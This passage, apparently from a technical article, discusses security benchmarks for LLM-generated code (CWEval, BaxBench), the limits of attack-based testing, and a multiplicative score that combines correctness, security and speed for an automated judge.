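Two weaknesses remain in nearly every model's programs. One lets a user forge entries in a log, and the other lets a user take control of part of a web server's response. Other weaknesses depend heavily on the programming language. Among working programs that had to verify a digital signature, 73% of those in Go were insecure, but only 4% of those in Python were, because the Python library forces the programmer to choose a fixed algorithm. A judge with time for only a few security tests could use such figures to decide which to write first.

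Part of the improvement over time may not be real, because CWEval is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training data. Some weaknesses are also tested by only one or two tasks, so their individual rates are uncertain.

### BaxBench attacks whole applications

*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing the complete backend of a web application, which runs on the server and answers users' requests. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 development frameworks in six languages, for 392 tasks. Functional tests first check that the application works. The benchmark then attacks the running application with requests that any user could send, and counts only the attacks that succeed.

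OpenAI's o1, the best model in the published results, wrote a correct application for 62% of tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct applications. At that rate, a model with a 62% score would produce a working application that withstood the attacks for about 31% of tasks. Because o1 dates from 2024, de Moura and colleagues' CWEval results are a better guide to current models, although they concern single functions.

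### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that a program is insecure, but a failed one rules out only that attack. A long run of passed tests can support a statistical bound on how often a program fails in ordinary use. That bound doesn't apply to security, because it assumes that inputs arrive at random, and an attacker chooses them. If one input in a billion breaks a program, 1,000 random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it and most users will never send it, but an attacker who has read the code may need only one try.

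The tests also check only for particular weaknesses. A program that passes CWEval's test for unsafe file access may still mishandle memory or passwords. If the tests are right, the shares of insecure programs reported in both benchmarks are therefore minimums. Despite its errors, a scanner is useful here because its warnings can suggest where to attack, and running the code can then confirm or dismiss each warning.

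### Experts' tests and the judge's own

People designed CWEval's tasks and tests, then checked the versions that language models translated into other programming languages. The benchmark therefore measures how securely a model writes code, not whether a judge could have written the attacks. Language models did write the input generators that EvalPerf and Themis use to test speed, but they had a known correct solution to rely on. ARBITER comes closer to a judge's situation because it looks for slow inputs without a known correct solution.

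These benchmarks provide little evidence about judges that write their own security tests, because none compares a judge's attacks with an expert's on the same programs. A model that leaves the same weakness in nearly all its programs may also fail to test for it. A general reminder about security may not be enough to prevent this. Asking for secure code raised the share of GPT-4o mini's programs that were both working and secure from 45% to 48%, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 40% to 37%. Both models are old, though, and writing secure code is a different task from attacking it. A judge would probably do better with a list of specific weaknesses to check for.

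Researchers could use CWEval's paired secure and insecure solutions to measure directly how well a judge writes security tests. The judge would write tests from the task description, and the researchers would count how often those tests accept the secure solution and reject the insecure one.

### Combining correctness, speed and security

A judge that measures correctness, security and speed still has to combine them into one decision. It can require a minimum for each, or add them up with weights. Suppose correctness is the share of functional tests passed, security is the share of attacks that fail, and speed is a score between 0 and 1. The weighted sum gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. The minimums require every functional test to pass, every attack to fail and a speed score of at least 0.5.

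| Program | Correctness | Speed | Security | Weighted sum | Meets all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a functional fault | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | no |
| Fast, open to one attack in five | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | no |
| Slower, with no known fault | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | yes |
| Does nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | no |

The weighted sum ranks the only acceptable program third and gives half marks to a program that does nothing. Different weights could correct this ranking, but the sum would still depend on how many tests of each kind the judge wrote, as would any score based on the fraction of tests passed.

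CWEval and EvalPerf both use thresholds where they matter most. CWEval counts a program as secure and working only if it passes both sets of tests, and EvalPerf measures the speed of correct programs only. A judge can combine the two approaches with the score

R = c · s · v,

where c is 1 if the program passes every functional test and 0 otherwise, s is 1 if every attack fails and 0 otherwise, and v is the speed score. The third program then scores 0.60 and the others 0. Speed still separates programs that are correct and withstand the attacks, but it can't make up for a fault in either respect.

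As with all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong test is enough to give a good program a score of 0. The judge should therefore confirm that a failed security test reveals a real weakness before it sets s to 0. For example, a script that only its author will run may not need to withstand hostile input.
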